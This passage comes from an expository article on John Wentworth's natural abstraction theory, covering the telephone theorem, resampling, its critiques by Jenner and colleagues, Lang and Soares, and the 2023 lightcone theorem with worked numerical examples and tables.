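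Wentworth also made the stronger claim that once F is known, parts of the system that are far apart are independent, whichever direction separates them. In the gear, anyone who knew the speed of rotation would learn nothing about the rattling of one chunk of metal from the rattling of a distant one. This independence doesn't follow just because F contains every telephone summary. F may contain other things too, and learning something extra can create a dependence, as learning whether the two coins match does.

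To rule this out, Wentworth relied on a factorisation theorem, which states that if the original variables interact only with their neighbours in a graph, the resampled variables still do so once the starting state is known. The layers would then remain a Markov chain, and the telephone argument would apply again. Any information that survived across the layers would have to be carried by a shared quantity, but the starting state already fixes that quantity's value, so it would provide no further information.

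Wentworth later told Jenner and colleagues that his proof of the factorisation theorem was wrong and that the theorem itself might be false. This doesn't affect the argument that F contains the telephone summaries, because that argument doesn't use factorisation. Jenner and colleagues gave their own version of this argument, but they hadn't formalised it and weren't sure it was provable.

Wentworth saw the agreement between redundancy and information at a distance as strong evidence that he was on the right track, because two intuitive ideas had turned out to be basically equivalent. But he didn't reach them independently. By his own account, he first noticed that the telephone theorem required redundancy, then worked out the resampling procedure from that, and only afterwards arrived at the intuition about pencils and gears.

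### Infinitely many variables and steps

Information can survive endless resampling only if some combinations of values are impossible, as with the perfect record of the coin, or if the system is infinite. Wentworth was mainly interested in infinite systems, where the survival of information depends on how one takes the limits.

His example is a stick and N independent measurements of its length. Each round redraws the length from the measurements, then every measurement from the new length. If a single measurement is typically off by σ, the length drifts by about σ√(2/N) per round. With 10,000 measurements, each off by about 1 millimetre, the length moves about 0.014 millimetres in one round and 0.14 in a hundred rounds.

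If sticks vary in length with a standard deviation of 10 millimetres, the current length carries this much information about the original one:

| Rounds | 100 measurements | 10,000 measurements | 1,000,000 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8 bits | 6.1 bits | 9.5 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.1 bits | 2.8 bits | 6.1 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0 bits | 0.1 bits | 2.8 bits |

The information goes to zero as the rounds continue with a fixed number of measurements, and grows without bound as the measurements increase with a fixed number of rounds. If both grow in proportion, it stays constant at a level that depends on their ratio. The definition of redundant information doesn't specify which of these limits to take.

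Wentworth knew about this problem. He said that, for practical purposes, the relevant information is whatever takes a long time to disappear. He wrote that he would handle the mathematics by ignoring it "and hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later". According to Jenner and colleagues, no mathematician had done so by March 2023. That year, Wentworth turned to resampling for a fixed number of steps.

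Starting with infinitely many variables doesn't solve the problem either. After any finite number of steps, almost all of them still have their original values, so nearly everything about the starting state survives, including details that appear in only one place. Reaching every variable even once would take infinitely many steps. Leon Lang, commenting on the 2022 post, also expected the information shared between the first and last states to be infinite in many such systems, in which case F could hardly be a small summary.

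It isn't clear that the process has a last state. The atoms in the gear keep getting new velocities for as long as it runs, so X^t, the state after t steps, never settles on a value. At most, the probability distribution of X^t given the starting state might converge. F would then be a summary of the starting state that determines this limiting distribution. Jenner and colleagues noted that it was unclear in what sense anything converges here, and without an answer F has no exact definition.

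Constraints that hold only in the limit cause another difficulty. The argument about F needs neighbouring layers to agree exactly, so that a wrong value has zero probability. The average string lengths in two neighbouring layers never quite agree, so redrawing a string moves its layer's average slightly, and these movements can add up. The limit of the averages over infinitely many layers is safer, because redrawing finitely many strings can't change it. Using this limit may repair the argument, but someone would have to show that infinitely many redraws don't change it either.

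### Duplicates and prior knowledge

F can also contain far too much. Suppose a system consists of a million random bits, each with exactly one duplicate. Whenever the procedure erases a bit, it restores that bit from the duplicate, so all million bits survive forever. F then contains the entire state of the system, although no bit appears in more than two places. It therefore trivially contains every telephone summary.

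Real objects are full of small-scale links between neighbours that could have a similar effect. Jenner and colleagues suggested requiring information to be present in many variables, which means forgetting several at once. If the procedure forgot two random bits at each step, it would eventually forget both members of each pair together and lose the information they share. But any fixed number has the same weakness, since a bit with three copies survives when only two variables are forgotten at a time, and there is no obvious principle for choosing the number. Natural latents, which Wentworth developed later, also require the shared information to be recoverable when any one part is missing.

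Redundancy also depends on what is initially uncertain. One reader couldn't tell which probability distribution Wentworth had in mind for the genomes. If it already specifies how common every mutation is, different people's genomes are independent draws, and one person's genome gives no information about another's. No information would then survive resampling. The mutation frequencies count as redundant information only if the distribution treats them as uncertain.

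Lang had a related worry that different observers might get different abstractions, which would undermine the hope that abstractions are natural. The universe may contain no real randomness, in which case resampling a patch of metal seems to mean predicting it from what some observer knows. In reply to another comment, Wentworth wrote that everything he was doing used a "God's eye" model, and that he expected natural abstractions to be the only things an agent inside that world could usefully measure. This takes the observer out of the definition, but someone still has to decide what the God's-eye model leaves uncertain.

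### The cost of the calculation

Wentworth thought the new results had made it feasible to calculate abstractions. He estimated that the time would grow roughly as the cube of the number of variables, so doubling that number would make the calculation take eight times as long. Ignoring constant factors, a computer doing 100 billion operations a second would need about 20 minutes for 50,000 variables, the size of his earlier random networks, and almost four months for a million. He said this was still too slow for the big models in which he expected to find interesting abstractions, and he had not yet begun empirical tests.

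The estimate relied on the factorisation theorem, whose proof was wrong. It also relied on his hope that, given the summary, the remaining details follow an exponential-family distribution (a class that includes the bell curve and has a compact formula). He told Jenner and colleagues that his proof of this had also failed and that the claim was 80% likely to be false.

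## 2023: what the theorem does not establish

In March 2023, Jenner and colleagues published their proof of the telephone theorem with a long list of things it doesn't prove. Some were possible misreadings, and others were claims Wentworth had made himself. Wentworth, who had seen a draft, conceded some points in the comments and disputed others. Lang had already raised a few more under the 2021 post.

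### Small summaries

Much of the appeal of Wentworth's idea depends on long-range summaries being small. In 2022, at the end of *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, he wrote that this was "now basically proven" for most physical systems, as long as his proofs held up. In the same paragraph he admitted that he hadn't yet dealt with the summary's dimension, meaning how many numbers it takes to write it down. Elsewhere he cited the telephone theorem itself as showing that distant parts of a large system interact only through a relatively low-dimensional summary.

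The theorem doesn't limit the size of the summary. Suppose the original message is a list of a million random bits and every player copies it perfectly. After any number of steps, the posterior puts all its probability on the original list. The posterior never changes, so it converges and the theorem holds, but the summary contains a million bits, as many as the message.

Others made the same leap, including one reader who thought the theorem explained the manifold hypothesis, the idea in machine learning that realistic data fill only a small part of the space of possible data. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers. The reader argued that chaos wipes out most of the detail about an object before it reaches the camera, so realistic images must vary in far fewer than 12,288 ways. That is probably true, but the theorem does not establish it, because the theorem would still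 hold if light delivered 12,288 independent facts to every camera.

Wentworth conceded the point. He said he had been "a bit overexcited", and that intuitions from physics had led him for a while to think of deterministic constraints as more or less implying low dimension. In hindsight he thought this was arguably not true in general. Physics itself has counterexamples. A row of a thousand weights linked by ideal, frictionless springs can vibrate in a thousand basic patterns, and the energy in each never changes, so the row has at least a thousand conserved quantities.

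Wentworth had been more careful in 2021, when a reader asked how the telephone theorem fitted with another of his results, the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. That theorem says, roughly, that if a low-dimensional summary exists, most of the system follows an exponential-family distribution. Wentworth answered that the telephone theorem doesn't rule out high-dimensional correlations, and that he hoped to find simple conditions that would. He suggested that a system that conserves a lot of information in one direction might have little capacity left for the directions at right angles to it. In his *Maxent and Abstractions* (2022), low dimension is still an assumption.

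Any proof about "dimension" also needs a definition of the term. Alternating the digits of 0.123 and 0.456 gives 0.142536, from which you can recover both numbers. Any list of numbers fits into a single number this way, so counting the numbers in a summary is only meaningful if the summary has to vary smoothly with what it summarises. Otherwise it is better to measure the summary's size in bits.

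Jenner and colleagues agreed with Wentworth that our universe has good low-dimensional summaries at large distances. They thought this belief rested on intuition and examples, and that the theorems should not count as significant evidence for it. No theorem about all possible systems could settle the question, since some mathematically possible systems clearly have no small summary. In a later review of the critique, a co-author wrote that he and Wentworth hadn't disagreed much in the comments, but that he still found Wentworth's writing on the subject "wildly more optimistic" than his own views.

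### Exact equality

The word "deterministic" suggests that neighbouring layers agree exactly, or at least with increasing probability as the layers get further away. Wentworth's own recap in *Maxent and Abstractions* states the constraint in the second form, with f_n(M_n) equal to f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}) "with probability approaching 1".

But the probability can be 0 at every layer. For example, the average lengths in the tree of strings get closer from one layer to the next but never match exactly. More frequent agreement does not guarantee that anything survives either, as the slower of the two improving copiers shows.

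The four-word game also fails this test, although it conserves the length exactly. The theorem requires f_n to keep all the information that layer n carries about the original word, and the first letter always carries a little. Someone who hears "fish" on the tenth whisper assigns a probability of 55.4% to "fish" being the original word, while someone who hears it on the eleventh assigns 54.3%. Neighbouring layers therefore never agree if f_n is the posterior. If f_n is the word itself, an equally good summary, they agree 90% of the time at every step.

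A weaker statement is true of the strings. If each cut is off by about 1 millimetre and every layer's average is rounded to the nearest tenth of a millimetre, the rounded averages of layers 9 and 10 differ roughly a quarter of the time, and those of layers 19 and 20 less than 1% of the time. The 2021 post allowed for this version, in which only the leading digits have to match. But rounding discards some of the information that survives.

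Wentworth knew that the equality could fail and had written a section about it. Jenner and colleagues guessed that many people missed the point anyway, especially those who had read only a summary such as his project update, which omits it. They blamed the informal style of his posts. One counterexample is enough to refute a precise claim, but a vague claim has several versions, and a critic has to refute each of them. The strings refute the version with exact equality but not the one with rounding.

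Wentworth replied that researchers should formalise an idea only once they have the right formalism. He didn't think he had it yet, so he had written his proofs at the level of detail he expected to carry over to the final theory. He also pointed out that academics have an incentive to make their work easy to defend, which isn't the same as finding the truth quickly. But he accepted at least part of the criticism, adding that "being both precise and readable at the same time is hard, man". Jenner was sympathetic to the argument about premature formality, but thought more precision would help Wentworth reach true and useful results faster.

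### How close the theorem is to a tautology

Lang's complaint under the 2021 post was more basic. His self-described "uncharitable summary" reduced the theorem to two statements: to predict M_0 from M_n, one needs to keep only the posterior, and as n grows, the posteriors from neighbouring layers get closer and closer together. He called the first a tautology and thought the second amounted to saying that information loss cannot continue forever.

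The notation makes this hard to see, because f could stand for something like a length or a temperature. With the posterior written out, the theorem describes how an observer's beliefs settle. Lang still found the mathematics interesting and said the proof hadn't been trivial to him.

Other readers valued the theorem more highly. One wrote a year later that it had stuck in their head and that the post was a good introduction to this kind of research. Another mentioned a machine-learning paper in which a neural network looks for features it can predict further into the future, on the assumption that these are better conserved. Wentworth thought this fit the theorem's predictions well. He had called the theorem a "ridiculously powerful mathematical tool" because it applies to any causal system and any sequence of nested blankets.

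The theorem does rule some things out. Suppose every even-numbered player announces the original bit correctly and every odd-numbered player tosses a coin. Someone who listens to the players in turn would switch between certainty and 50% forever. This can't happen in a Markov chain, where the posterior has to converge. Anyone who observed it would know that something besides the announcements was passing down the line, and might look for a note that the even-numbered players hand to each other.

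The theorem gives no reason to expect that the posterior for a gear or a gas reduces to something simple, and Wentworth's case for the theorem depends heavily on that reduction. In 2021 he wrote that estimates of deterministic constraints are a much narrower class than probability distributions in general. He was right, because most posteriors don't carry over unchanged from one layer to the next, but the narrower class can still contain enormous, unreadable objects, like the posterior over a million copied bits.

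### Sender and receiver

Lang also noticed that the theorem runs in the opposite direction from an abstraction. It fixes the thing to be predicted, M_0, and varies the layer used to predict it, so f_n is a summary of the distant layer. In the toaster example, f_n summarises the air across the room and keeps whatever information that air carries about the toaster. Under the 2020 definition, an abstraction is a summary of the toaster itself, for predicting everything far away. Lang couldn't see how the theorem justifies discarding details of a nearby object because they don't matter to distant ones.

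By the minimal map lemma, the smallest exact summary of M_0 for predicting M_n is the distribution P(M_n | M_0). Two starting values can share a summary only if they lead to exactly the same probabilities at layer n. Moving further out never creates new distinctions between them, because the probabilities for the next layer follow from those for this one:

P(M_{n+1} | M_0) = Σ P(M_{n+1} | m_n) · P(m_n | M_0),

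where the sum runs over the possible values m_n of layer n. If two starting values give the same probabilities for M_n, they also do so for M_{n+1}. The summary can therefore stay the same or get coarser as the distance grows.

But it need not get coarser. With the 10% copier, the probability that the nth copy reads 1 is (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2 if the original was 1 and (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2 if it was 0. These two probabilities differ from each other for every n.

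| Copies | Chance of reading 1 if the original was 1 | Chance of reading 1 if the original was 0 | Information about the original | Size of the exact summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.531 bits | 1 bit |
| 10 | 55.4% | 44.6% | 0.0083 bits | 1 bit |
| 20 | 50.6% | 49.4% | 0.0001 bits | 1 bit |
| 100 | 50.00000001% | 49.99999999% | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ bits | 1 bit |
| Limit | 50% | 50% | 0 bits | 0 bits |

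Predicting the hundredth copy as well as possible still requires remembering the original bit, although remembering it barely improves the prediction. All four words in the four-word game also stay distinct at every finite distance, even though only their length survives in the limit. A chain that repeats the same step can merge two starting values exactly only if the step's table of probabilities has an eigenvalue of 0. The table for a copier that flips bits half the time has one, but almost any small change to that copier removes it.

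An approximate version of the summary does shrink. For any two starting values, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event at layer n never increases along a Markov chain. Between "fish" and "dish", this difference is 0.8ⁿ, which falls below 1 percentage point at the 21st whisper. Between "fish" and "cat", it stays at 100 points. From the 21st whisper on, a summary with an allowed error of 1 point can therefore omit the first letter and keep only the length.

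This repair requires someone to choose a tolerance, and starting values don't always fall into distinct groups. If a thermometer across the room can hardly distinguish a toaster at 150 degrees from one at 151, or 151 from 152, it may still easily distinguish 150 from 200. There are then many ways to divide the temperatures into acceptable groups, and no single smallest summary for different observers to agree on.

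An abstraction should also serve many receivers at once. Suppose an object stores a million random bits, and a million distant people each receive a different one. A one-bit summary is enough to predict what any one person receives, but predicting what all of them receive takes the whole list. The 2022 resampling version was meant to cover every direction with one summary F, which would solve part of this problem. But F summarizes the entire system, so it doesn't identify which details of one nearby object are safe to ignore.

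### The choice of variables

Within one sequence of blankets, the choice of layers mostly has little effect, since skipping every second layer leaves the same amount of information in the limit. Resampling removed the need to choose a sequence, but the variables must still be chosen. For example, if two copies of a bit are merged into one variable, the bit no longer counts as redundant.

Jenner and colleagues gave a more interesting example, with two particles on a line that are either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. Suppose, for instance, that both are near +1 metre or both near −1 metre, with equal probability, and that each position has an independent bell-curve error of about 10 centimetres. Either position reveals which side the pair is on, so the positions share 1 bit. Resampling preserves this bit, because someone who forgets the position of one particle can infer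 its side from the other.

Physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the difference between the two positions. This description contains the same information about the pair, but only the centre of mass depends on the side. The difference depends only on the two errors and is independent of the centre of mass, so the two variables share 0 bits. Someone who forgets the centre of mass and redraws it from the difference will put the pair on the wrong side half the time. Changing the variables has removed the redundant information without changing the particles.

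Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours one way of dividing up the world. Interactions are local, so the natural variables are the states of small patches of spacetime, and it makes no sense to use a variable that mixes the states of five widely separated patches. An evolving creature's senses wouldn't mix them that way either. He argued that the choice of how to describe each patch makes no difference as long as the procedure can redraw a small set of variables together. In the example, redrawing both particles at once loses the side under either description, so the pair has no redundant information.

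Jenner was tentatively sceptical. Physicists also describe large numbers of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it, which he thought was a very reasonable choice. If a thousand particles are all on the same side, redrawing ten positions at a time preserves the information about which side they are on, because the other 990 positions still show it. In the centre-of-mass description, only the centre of mass shows the side, so redrawing that one variable loses the information.

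Jenner also doubted that locality could rule such descriptions out, because many small local changes can add up to a large one. For example, someone could replace the first two positions with their average and their difference, then combine that average with the third position in the same way, and so on. Each step involves only two neighbouring variables, but after 999 steps one variable is the centre of mass of all thousand particles. Physicists call the resulting variables Jacobi coordinates. Wentworth's proposal needs a rule that allows each step but forbids the whole sequence, and Jenner didn't see how to write one.

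Locality does give a good reason to prefer the positions. An observer next to one particle can see where it is, whereas finding the centre of mass means visiting all thousand. But this reason depends on what observers can easily measure, and the theorem includes nothing about observers or how hard measurements are. It also leaves open how large a patch should be and how many variables count as a small set.

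### Information that is too hard to decode

Mutual information measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could learn, which may be more than an observer with limited computing power could. Jenner and colleagues illustrated this with a one-way permutation, a one-to-one scrambling that is easy to carry out and practically impossible to undo.

A small version takes a number x from 1 to 10 and gives the remainder when 2ˣ is divided by 11. The results for x = 1 to 10 are 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1. Each result occurs exactly once, so anybody can use this list to recover x. With a suitable prime of several hundred digits in place of 11, a computer can still calculate the result in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows how to recover x in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. The mutual information between x and the result is as large as it can be in both cases.

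Suppose each player in the telephone game scrambles the number they hear in this way. As with the exact snapshots of the gas, the theorem counts all the information as perfectly conserved, because f_n can undo all n rounds of scrambling, even though the number would seem unrelated to the original to a listener at the end of the line. The theorem can therefore overstate what a distant observer could find out, but it can't understate it, because no computation can recover anything from a layer that carries zero bits.

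Wentworth hypothesizes that different minds arrive at the same abstractions. For this to make one mind's concepts intelligible to another, translating between them has to be reasonably easy. The theorem does not establish that it is, because two minds could hold identical information in forms that neither could convert into the other's, and every quantity in the theorem would be the same for both.

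The theorem also does not distinguish between convenient and inconvenient descriptions that are easy to convert into each other. Suppose information about both the speed and the temperature of a gear survives over long distances, and the gear turns at 100 revolutions per minute at 20 degrees. One observer records 100 and 20, and another records their sum and difference, 120 and 80. Both records contain the same information, so the theorem can't identify speed and temperature as the natural concepts and the sum and difference as an odd mixture. Jenner and colleagues pointed out that the mathematics defines only the surviving information as a whole and never divides it into separate concepts.

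The critique cites a version of information theory, developed by other researchers, that takes computational limits into account. According to the critique, most of Wentworth's results might carry over to it, but very plausibly only with substantial extra work and important changes. A later reviewer of the critique wanted the theory to address learning as well. If all minds are supposed to learn the same abstractions, it matters which ones a mind can learn from a realistic amount of data and computation.

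Wentworth fully agreed that his results ignored how minds encode abstractions. He said that problem had been his main focus over the previous month and probably would be for the near future.

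## Finite distances and the lightcone theorem

Jenner and colleagues argued that the telephone theorem deals with the wrong distances, using the example of a spinning gear. A person standing a few feet away can see how fast the gear turns and use that speed to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. For an observer in another galaxy, the speed matters no more than the jiggling of one atom, because noise has wiped out both. Waiting has the same effect as moving away, so nobody at the heat death of the universe, when its energy has spread out evenly, will be able to tell how fast the gear once turned. Nothing about the gear remains after unlimited layers, but people use concepts like "rotation speed" across a room or over an afternoon.

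They thought finite distances raise different research questions. For example, information might disappear in distinct stages, giving clearly separate levels of abstraction, or so gradually that the levels blend together. This was one of several gaps that made them doubt Wentworth's estimate that the core theory was "80% nailed down".

Wentworth agreed with the objection and said he had been working on it for a couple of months. Jenner replied that the existing results might contain useful ideas, but that most of the work would be turning them into non-trivial statements about finite systems. Wentworth answered that Jenner's instincts were perhaps better than his own, since the finite case had been "more difficult than I expected".

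### Finitely many windows

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, made a harsher version of the complaint in 2023, after questioning Wentworth at length. He was examining a version of the resampling result, not the telephone theorem itself.

It concerns an infinite list of variables X_1, X_2, and so on. F(X) is the most detailed summary of the list that never changes when someone redraws a single variable given all the others. Let f(X) be any quantity with finite entropy, and pick any endless sequence of distinct variables from the list. Wentworth claimed that

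I(f(X); the sequence from its kth member on | F(X)) → 0 as k → ∞.

So for an observer who knows F, variables far enough along the sequence give almost no further information about f(X).

Soares tried to understand the theorem by building small examples. It failed for a sequence that repeats one variable forever, and Wentworth explained that the variables had to be distinct. But a finite list of distinct variables runs out, so there is no limit to take. Soares then found an infinite example in which the information in the limit differed from the limit of the information in larger and larger finite systems. He wanted to know what this could teach him about windows. Wentworth had in mind the kind of redundancy that lets someone who forgets what one window looks like infer its probable height and tint from other windows, but Soares objected that there are only finitely many windows.

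The finite and infinite answers can differ completely. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and makes many separate records of the result, each wrong 10% of the time. If there are infinitely many records, redrawing one of them can't change the percentage that read heads, so F contains the result of the toss. If there are only a thousand, enough redrawing will eventually produce every combination of values, so F contains nothing, even though each redraw of the coin has less than a 1 in 10²⁰⁰ chance of changing it.

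Soares pointed out that physicists often use equations that work for finite systems and ignore mathematicians' complaints about what happens at infinity. Wentworth's equation worked at infinity but gave nothing interesting for any finite system. Soares still thought a repair was plausible and wanted to see one. He also used dice to explain why a standard formula of statistical mechanics works when the part being studied is a small fraction of the system. If two dice add up to 5, neither can be a six. If two thousand dice add up to 5,000, the average is the same, but any particular die is a six about 5.4% of the time, and the exact total gives practically no information about that die beyond what the average gives. A finite version of Wentworth's theorem could similarly describe how extra information fades as a system grows.

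In a comment, Soares made the same complaint about the telephone theorem, arguing that it applies only to the infinite case and isn't the limit of any sensible finite statement. The second claim is too harsh, because the identity between lost information and KL divergence holds between any two layers and limits how far the posterior can move between them. But an observer at layer n has no general way of knowing how much more information the chain will lose.

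### Two quantities that fade at different speeds

Suppose an object has two unrelated properties that both follow a bell curve. As messages about the object pass outward, each layer keeps 99% of the previous layer's correlation with the first property and 50% of its correlation with the second. After n layers, the correlation with the original value is rⁿ, where r is 0.99 or 0.5, and the information that remains is

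I = −½ log₂(1 − r²ⁿ).

| Layers | Information about the property that keeps 99% | Information about the property that keeps 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.83 bits | 0.21 bits |
| 5 | 1.69 bits | 0.0007 bits |
| 20 | 0.80 bits | 7 × 10⁻¹³ bits |
| 100 | 0.10 bits | 4 × 10⁻⁶¹ bits |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ bits | less than 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ bits |
| Limit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

At a distance of twenty layers, the more durable property is easily worth tracking and the other is worthless. By a thousand layers, both are gone. The telephone theorem covers only the last row of the table, where it treats the two properties alike.

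An exact summary doesn't separate them either, because it has to keep both at every finite distance, but a cut-off does. If anything below 0.01 bits counts as lost, the 50% property matters for 3 layers and the 99% property for 213, so from layer 4 to layer 213 a good summary contains only the 99% property. With a cut-off of 0.001 bits, the two properties matter for 4 and 327 layers. The choice of cut-off moves the edges of the middle range, but the range is wide enough that most distances within it are unaffected.

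If the properties kept 99% and 98% instead, their ranges would overlap much more. With hundreds of properties, and the fraction kept spread evenly between 50% and 99%, the summary would shrink slightly at almost every distance. The telephone theorem does not rule out this smooth transition, which Jenner and colleagues had asked about.

### Plateaus

An infinite limit can still be a good approximation for a finite distance. One reader compared Wentworth's limits with collision calculations in particle physics, which treat the particles as starting infinitely far apart in the distant past and ending infinitely far apart in the distant future. This works because the detector is very far away compared with the size of the collision. The reader added that the method has problems over cosmic distances, because an expanding universe has no suitable "infinitely far away".

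For an abstraction, the equivalent of the detector's position would be a range of distances over which the amount of information hardly changes. Suppose listeners in the four-word game also get the length wrong once in a million whispers, swapping "fish" with "cat" or "dish" with "hat".

| Whispers | Information about the original word |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.531 bits |
| 10 | 1.008 bits |
| 100 | 0.999 bits |
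| 1,000 | 0.989 bits |
| 100,000 | 0.561 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 0.013 bits |

In the limit, no information survives. But the amount that survives barely changes between ten whispers and a thousand, and any player in that range would agree that the length is what gets through. The original game, in which players hear length perfectly, describes these players very well, though it gives the wrong limit.

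The information about the pair of bell-curve properties has no such plateau. It falls by 0.12 bits between the fifth and sixth layers and keeps falling steadily. In a middle range only one property matters, but the information about that property falls throughout. So "the abstraction at this distance" can have a clear meaning even when the information curve has no flat part.

Soares described a similar plateau in how much extra knowledge helps prediction. Suppose someone has to predict the velocity of a specific particle in a box of gas after a long time. If they know the average energy per particle, they can work out the bell-curve distribution for its velocity. Learning more about the starting positions doesn't help until they know nearly everything and can simulate every collision. Soares called the range between those two levels of knowledge a "vast barren plateau", on which even a far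 more intelligent predictor would do no better than a physicist. He hoped that concepts such as "tree" and "window" were somewhat like this, but didn't think Wentworth's mathematics showed that they were.

### The new telephone theorem

Wentworth told Jenner and colleagues about a result for finding plateaus without a Markov chain, and they sketched it in an appendix in 2023. The result starts with variables X_1, …, X_n and a target Y.

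1. Measure how much information all the variables together give about Y.
2. Remove the variable whose removal costs the most information about Y.
3. Do the same with the variables that are left, until none remain.

For any ε greater than H(Y)/n, at least one of the n removals must reduce the information about Y by less than ε. The variables can't give more than H(Y) bits about Y, so all n removals together reduce it by at most H(Y). If each removal reduced it by ε or more, the total reduction would be at least nε, which is greater than H(Y).

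The procedure always removes the variable whose loss would take away the most information about Y. So when a removal loses less than ε bits, removing any other remaining variable would lose less than ε bits too. For a target with 10 bits of entropy and a million variables, ε can be just over 0.00001 bits. The argument uses the same kind of counting that limits how many lossy steps a game of telephone can have, but the variables no longer need to be in any order. The hypothesis is that interesting abstractions are found at these plateaus, where removing any single remaining variable would lose almost no information about Y.

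The theorem guarantees a plateau, but not an interesting one. If one variable is a perfect record of Y and the others are unrelated to Y, the first removal loses all the information about Y and the next loses none, so the guaranteed plateau is at zero bits. At the other extreme, duplicated bits cause the same problem here as they did for resampling. If Y is a thousand random bits and the variables are two copies of each bit, there is a plateau at the start that contains all thousand bits.

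This version also replaces redundancy within a system with redundancy about a chosen target. The field of partial information decomposition already studies this kind of redundancy for small numbers of variables. It divides what two sources reveal about a target into information that both contain, information that only one contains, and information that appears only when they are combined. If the sources are two coin flips and the target is whether they match, all the information is of the last kind. Researchers proposed several properties that a measure of redundancy ought to have, then proved that no measure could have all of them. Wentworth told Jenner and colleagues that he didn't find the field useful for his purposes, because he expected redundancy to have the properties he wanted only in large systems.

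### The lightcone theorem

In May 2023, Wentworth published a theorem that holds exactly at finite distances, and credited David Lorell with contributing to the ideas. Wentworth began with the resampling procedure and stopped it after a fixed number of rounds.

The variables form a graph, and two of them are adjacent if one is the other's parent or if they share a child. The distance between two variables is the number of links on the shortest path between them.

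1. Draw a starting state X⁰ from the joint distribution of all the variables.
2. In each round, take a set of variables, no two of them adjacent, and redraw each one from its distribution given its neighbours.
3. Stop after T rounds and call the final state X^T.

The lightcone theorem states that any sets of variables in X^T that are at least 2T links apart are independent given X⁰. The independence is exact for every T. Wentworth wrote that a year earlier he would have expected something like this to hold only approximately, and only for large T.

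For example, take a long row of bits in which each bit copies the one to its left and gets it wrong 10% of the time. The first round redraws every second bit given its neighbours, and the second round redraws the others the same way. A bit between two 1s comes out as 1 with probability 98.8% (odds of 81 to 1), and a bit between a 1 and a 0 is equally likely to come out either way. After both rounds, bits four places apart still share 0.12 bits of information, as they did in the original row. But given the starting row, the two bits are independent.

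The starting state X⁰ must be drawn from the system's joint distribution because redrawing preserves that distribution, which makes X^T a sample from it too. A reader pointed out that the independence would hold for any starting state, and Wentworth agreed. But if X⁰ came from another distribution, X^T would generally not have the distribution of the system he wanted to describe.

A Gibbs sampler run backwards is also a Gibbs sampler, so we can treat a real system as X^T and construct a suitable X⁰ by running the T rounds on it in reverse order. This X⁰ is in effect a blurred version of the system, and it accounts for everything that distant parts of the original have in common.

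### The proof

Wentworth's proof compares the procedure with an altered version of it.

1. Choose a region R. The variables exactly T links from R form a shell around it. Every path from R to anything further away crosses the shell, so the shell is a Markov blanket.
2. Run the procedure again from the same starting state and with the same random draws, but never redraw the shell.
3. In this altered run, anyone who knows X⁰ knows the state of the shell in every round. The inside and the outside can affect each other only through the shell, so they are independent given X⁰.
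4. Compare the two runs. After one round they can differ only on the shell. Each variable depends only on its neighbours when someone redraws it, so a difference spreads by at most one link per round. After T rounds it has spread at most T − 1 links from the shell. Going inward, it is still one link short of R. Going outward, it is at most 2T − 1 links from R.
5. R and everything at least 2T links from it are therefore the same in both runs. They are independent given X⁰ in the altered run, so they are independent given X⁰ in the original one too.

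For more than two regions, one can apply the same argument again to the variables outside the first region. The lightcone theorem takes its name from physics, where the light cone of an event contains every place and time that light from the event could reach. In the theorem, influence can spread by at most one link per round.

A reader suggested a shorter proof, and Wentworth thought it would probably work. Each redraw uses its own independent randomness. A variable's final value depends only on X⁰ and the randomness in redraws at most T − 1 links away. If two variables are at least 2T − 1 links apart, no redraw affects both, so their final values are independent given X⁰. This argument also handles any number of regions at once, and it needs one link less distance than Wentworth's.

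Both proofs need the schedule of redraws fixed in advance. Suppose a single coin toss decided whether to redraw two distant variables or leave both alone. An observer who knew X⁰ and saw that one had changed would learn that the other had probably been redrawn too, so the two would not be independent. The 2022 procedure, which picks a variable at random each time, meets the condition only if the observer also knows which variables it picked.

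### What it adds to the infinite limit

The lightcone theorem removes two of the difficulties with the 2022 resampling argument. That argument also claimed that distant parts of a system are independent given a summary, but it relied on the factorisation theorem whose proof was wrong. The lightcone theorem gives exact independence without the factorisation theorem. It also applies to a finite graph and a finite number of rounds, so there is no need to choose whether the variables or the rounds go to infinity first.

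T also sets the distance at which the theorem applies. When T is small, X⁰ still resembles X^T in detail, and the theorem covers regions that are fairly close together. As T increases, X⁰ retains less about X^T, and the theorem covers only regions further apart. Someone interested in a gear from across a room would use a smaller T than someone interested in it from across a city.

The starting state X⁰ is a poor summary because it contains as many variables as the system, and much of its detail has no bearing on X^T because the redrawing has wiped it out. Wentworth therefore defined a smaller summary, Λ (lambda), as the probability distribution of X^T given X⁰. By the minimal map lemma, Λ keeps all the information in X⁰ that is relevant to X^T and nothing else. But the lemma only covers exact summaries, and Wentworth said that Λ need not be the smallest approximate summary or an efficient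 way to write the information down.

For the approximation, Wentworth proposed using the eigenvalues of the table of probabilities for a round of redrawing, much as they determine what a repeated noisy step preserves. Patterns with small eigenvalues fade quickly, so one could drop them. But information is calculated from logarithms of probabilities, and a tiny error in a probability close to zero can change its logarithm enormously. Applying the method to the logarithms avoids this but makes the results for successive rounds harder to combine. He was still working on theorems that would fully justify the version with logarithms.

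For an efficient description, he borrowed a technique from statistical mechanics. Divide the system into large regions with narrow gaps of at least 2T links between them. The regions are independent given Λ, so

ln P(all the regions | Λ) = Σ ln P(region i | Λ).

If the regions contain nearly all the variables, the sum may be close to the value for the entire system. For example, if T is 10 and the regions are cubes of 1,000 variables on a side in a three-dimensional grid, the gaps hold about 5.5% of the variables. Wentworth called ignoring them "extremely sketchy", although he thought it could work for some purposes. Ignoring the gap variables is risky because all interaction between neighbouring regions passes through them.

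If the approximation holds and Λ can be written down with at most half as many numbers as there are variables, the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem might apply. Λ would then be roughly a sum of contributions from the separate regions, with a limited number of exceptions, just as a gas's total energy is the sum of the energies of its parts. Wentworth admitted that this argument involved a lot of handwaving. It also assumes that Λ needs so few numbers, and the lightcone theorem gives no reason to believe that.

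### Whether the theorem is about abstraction

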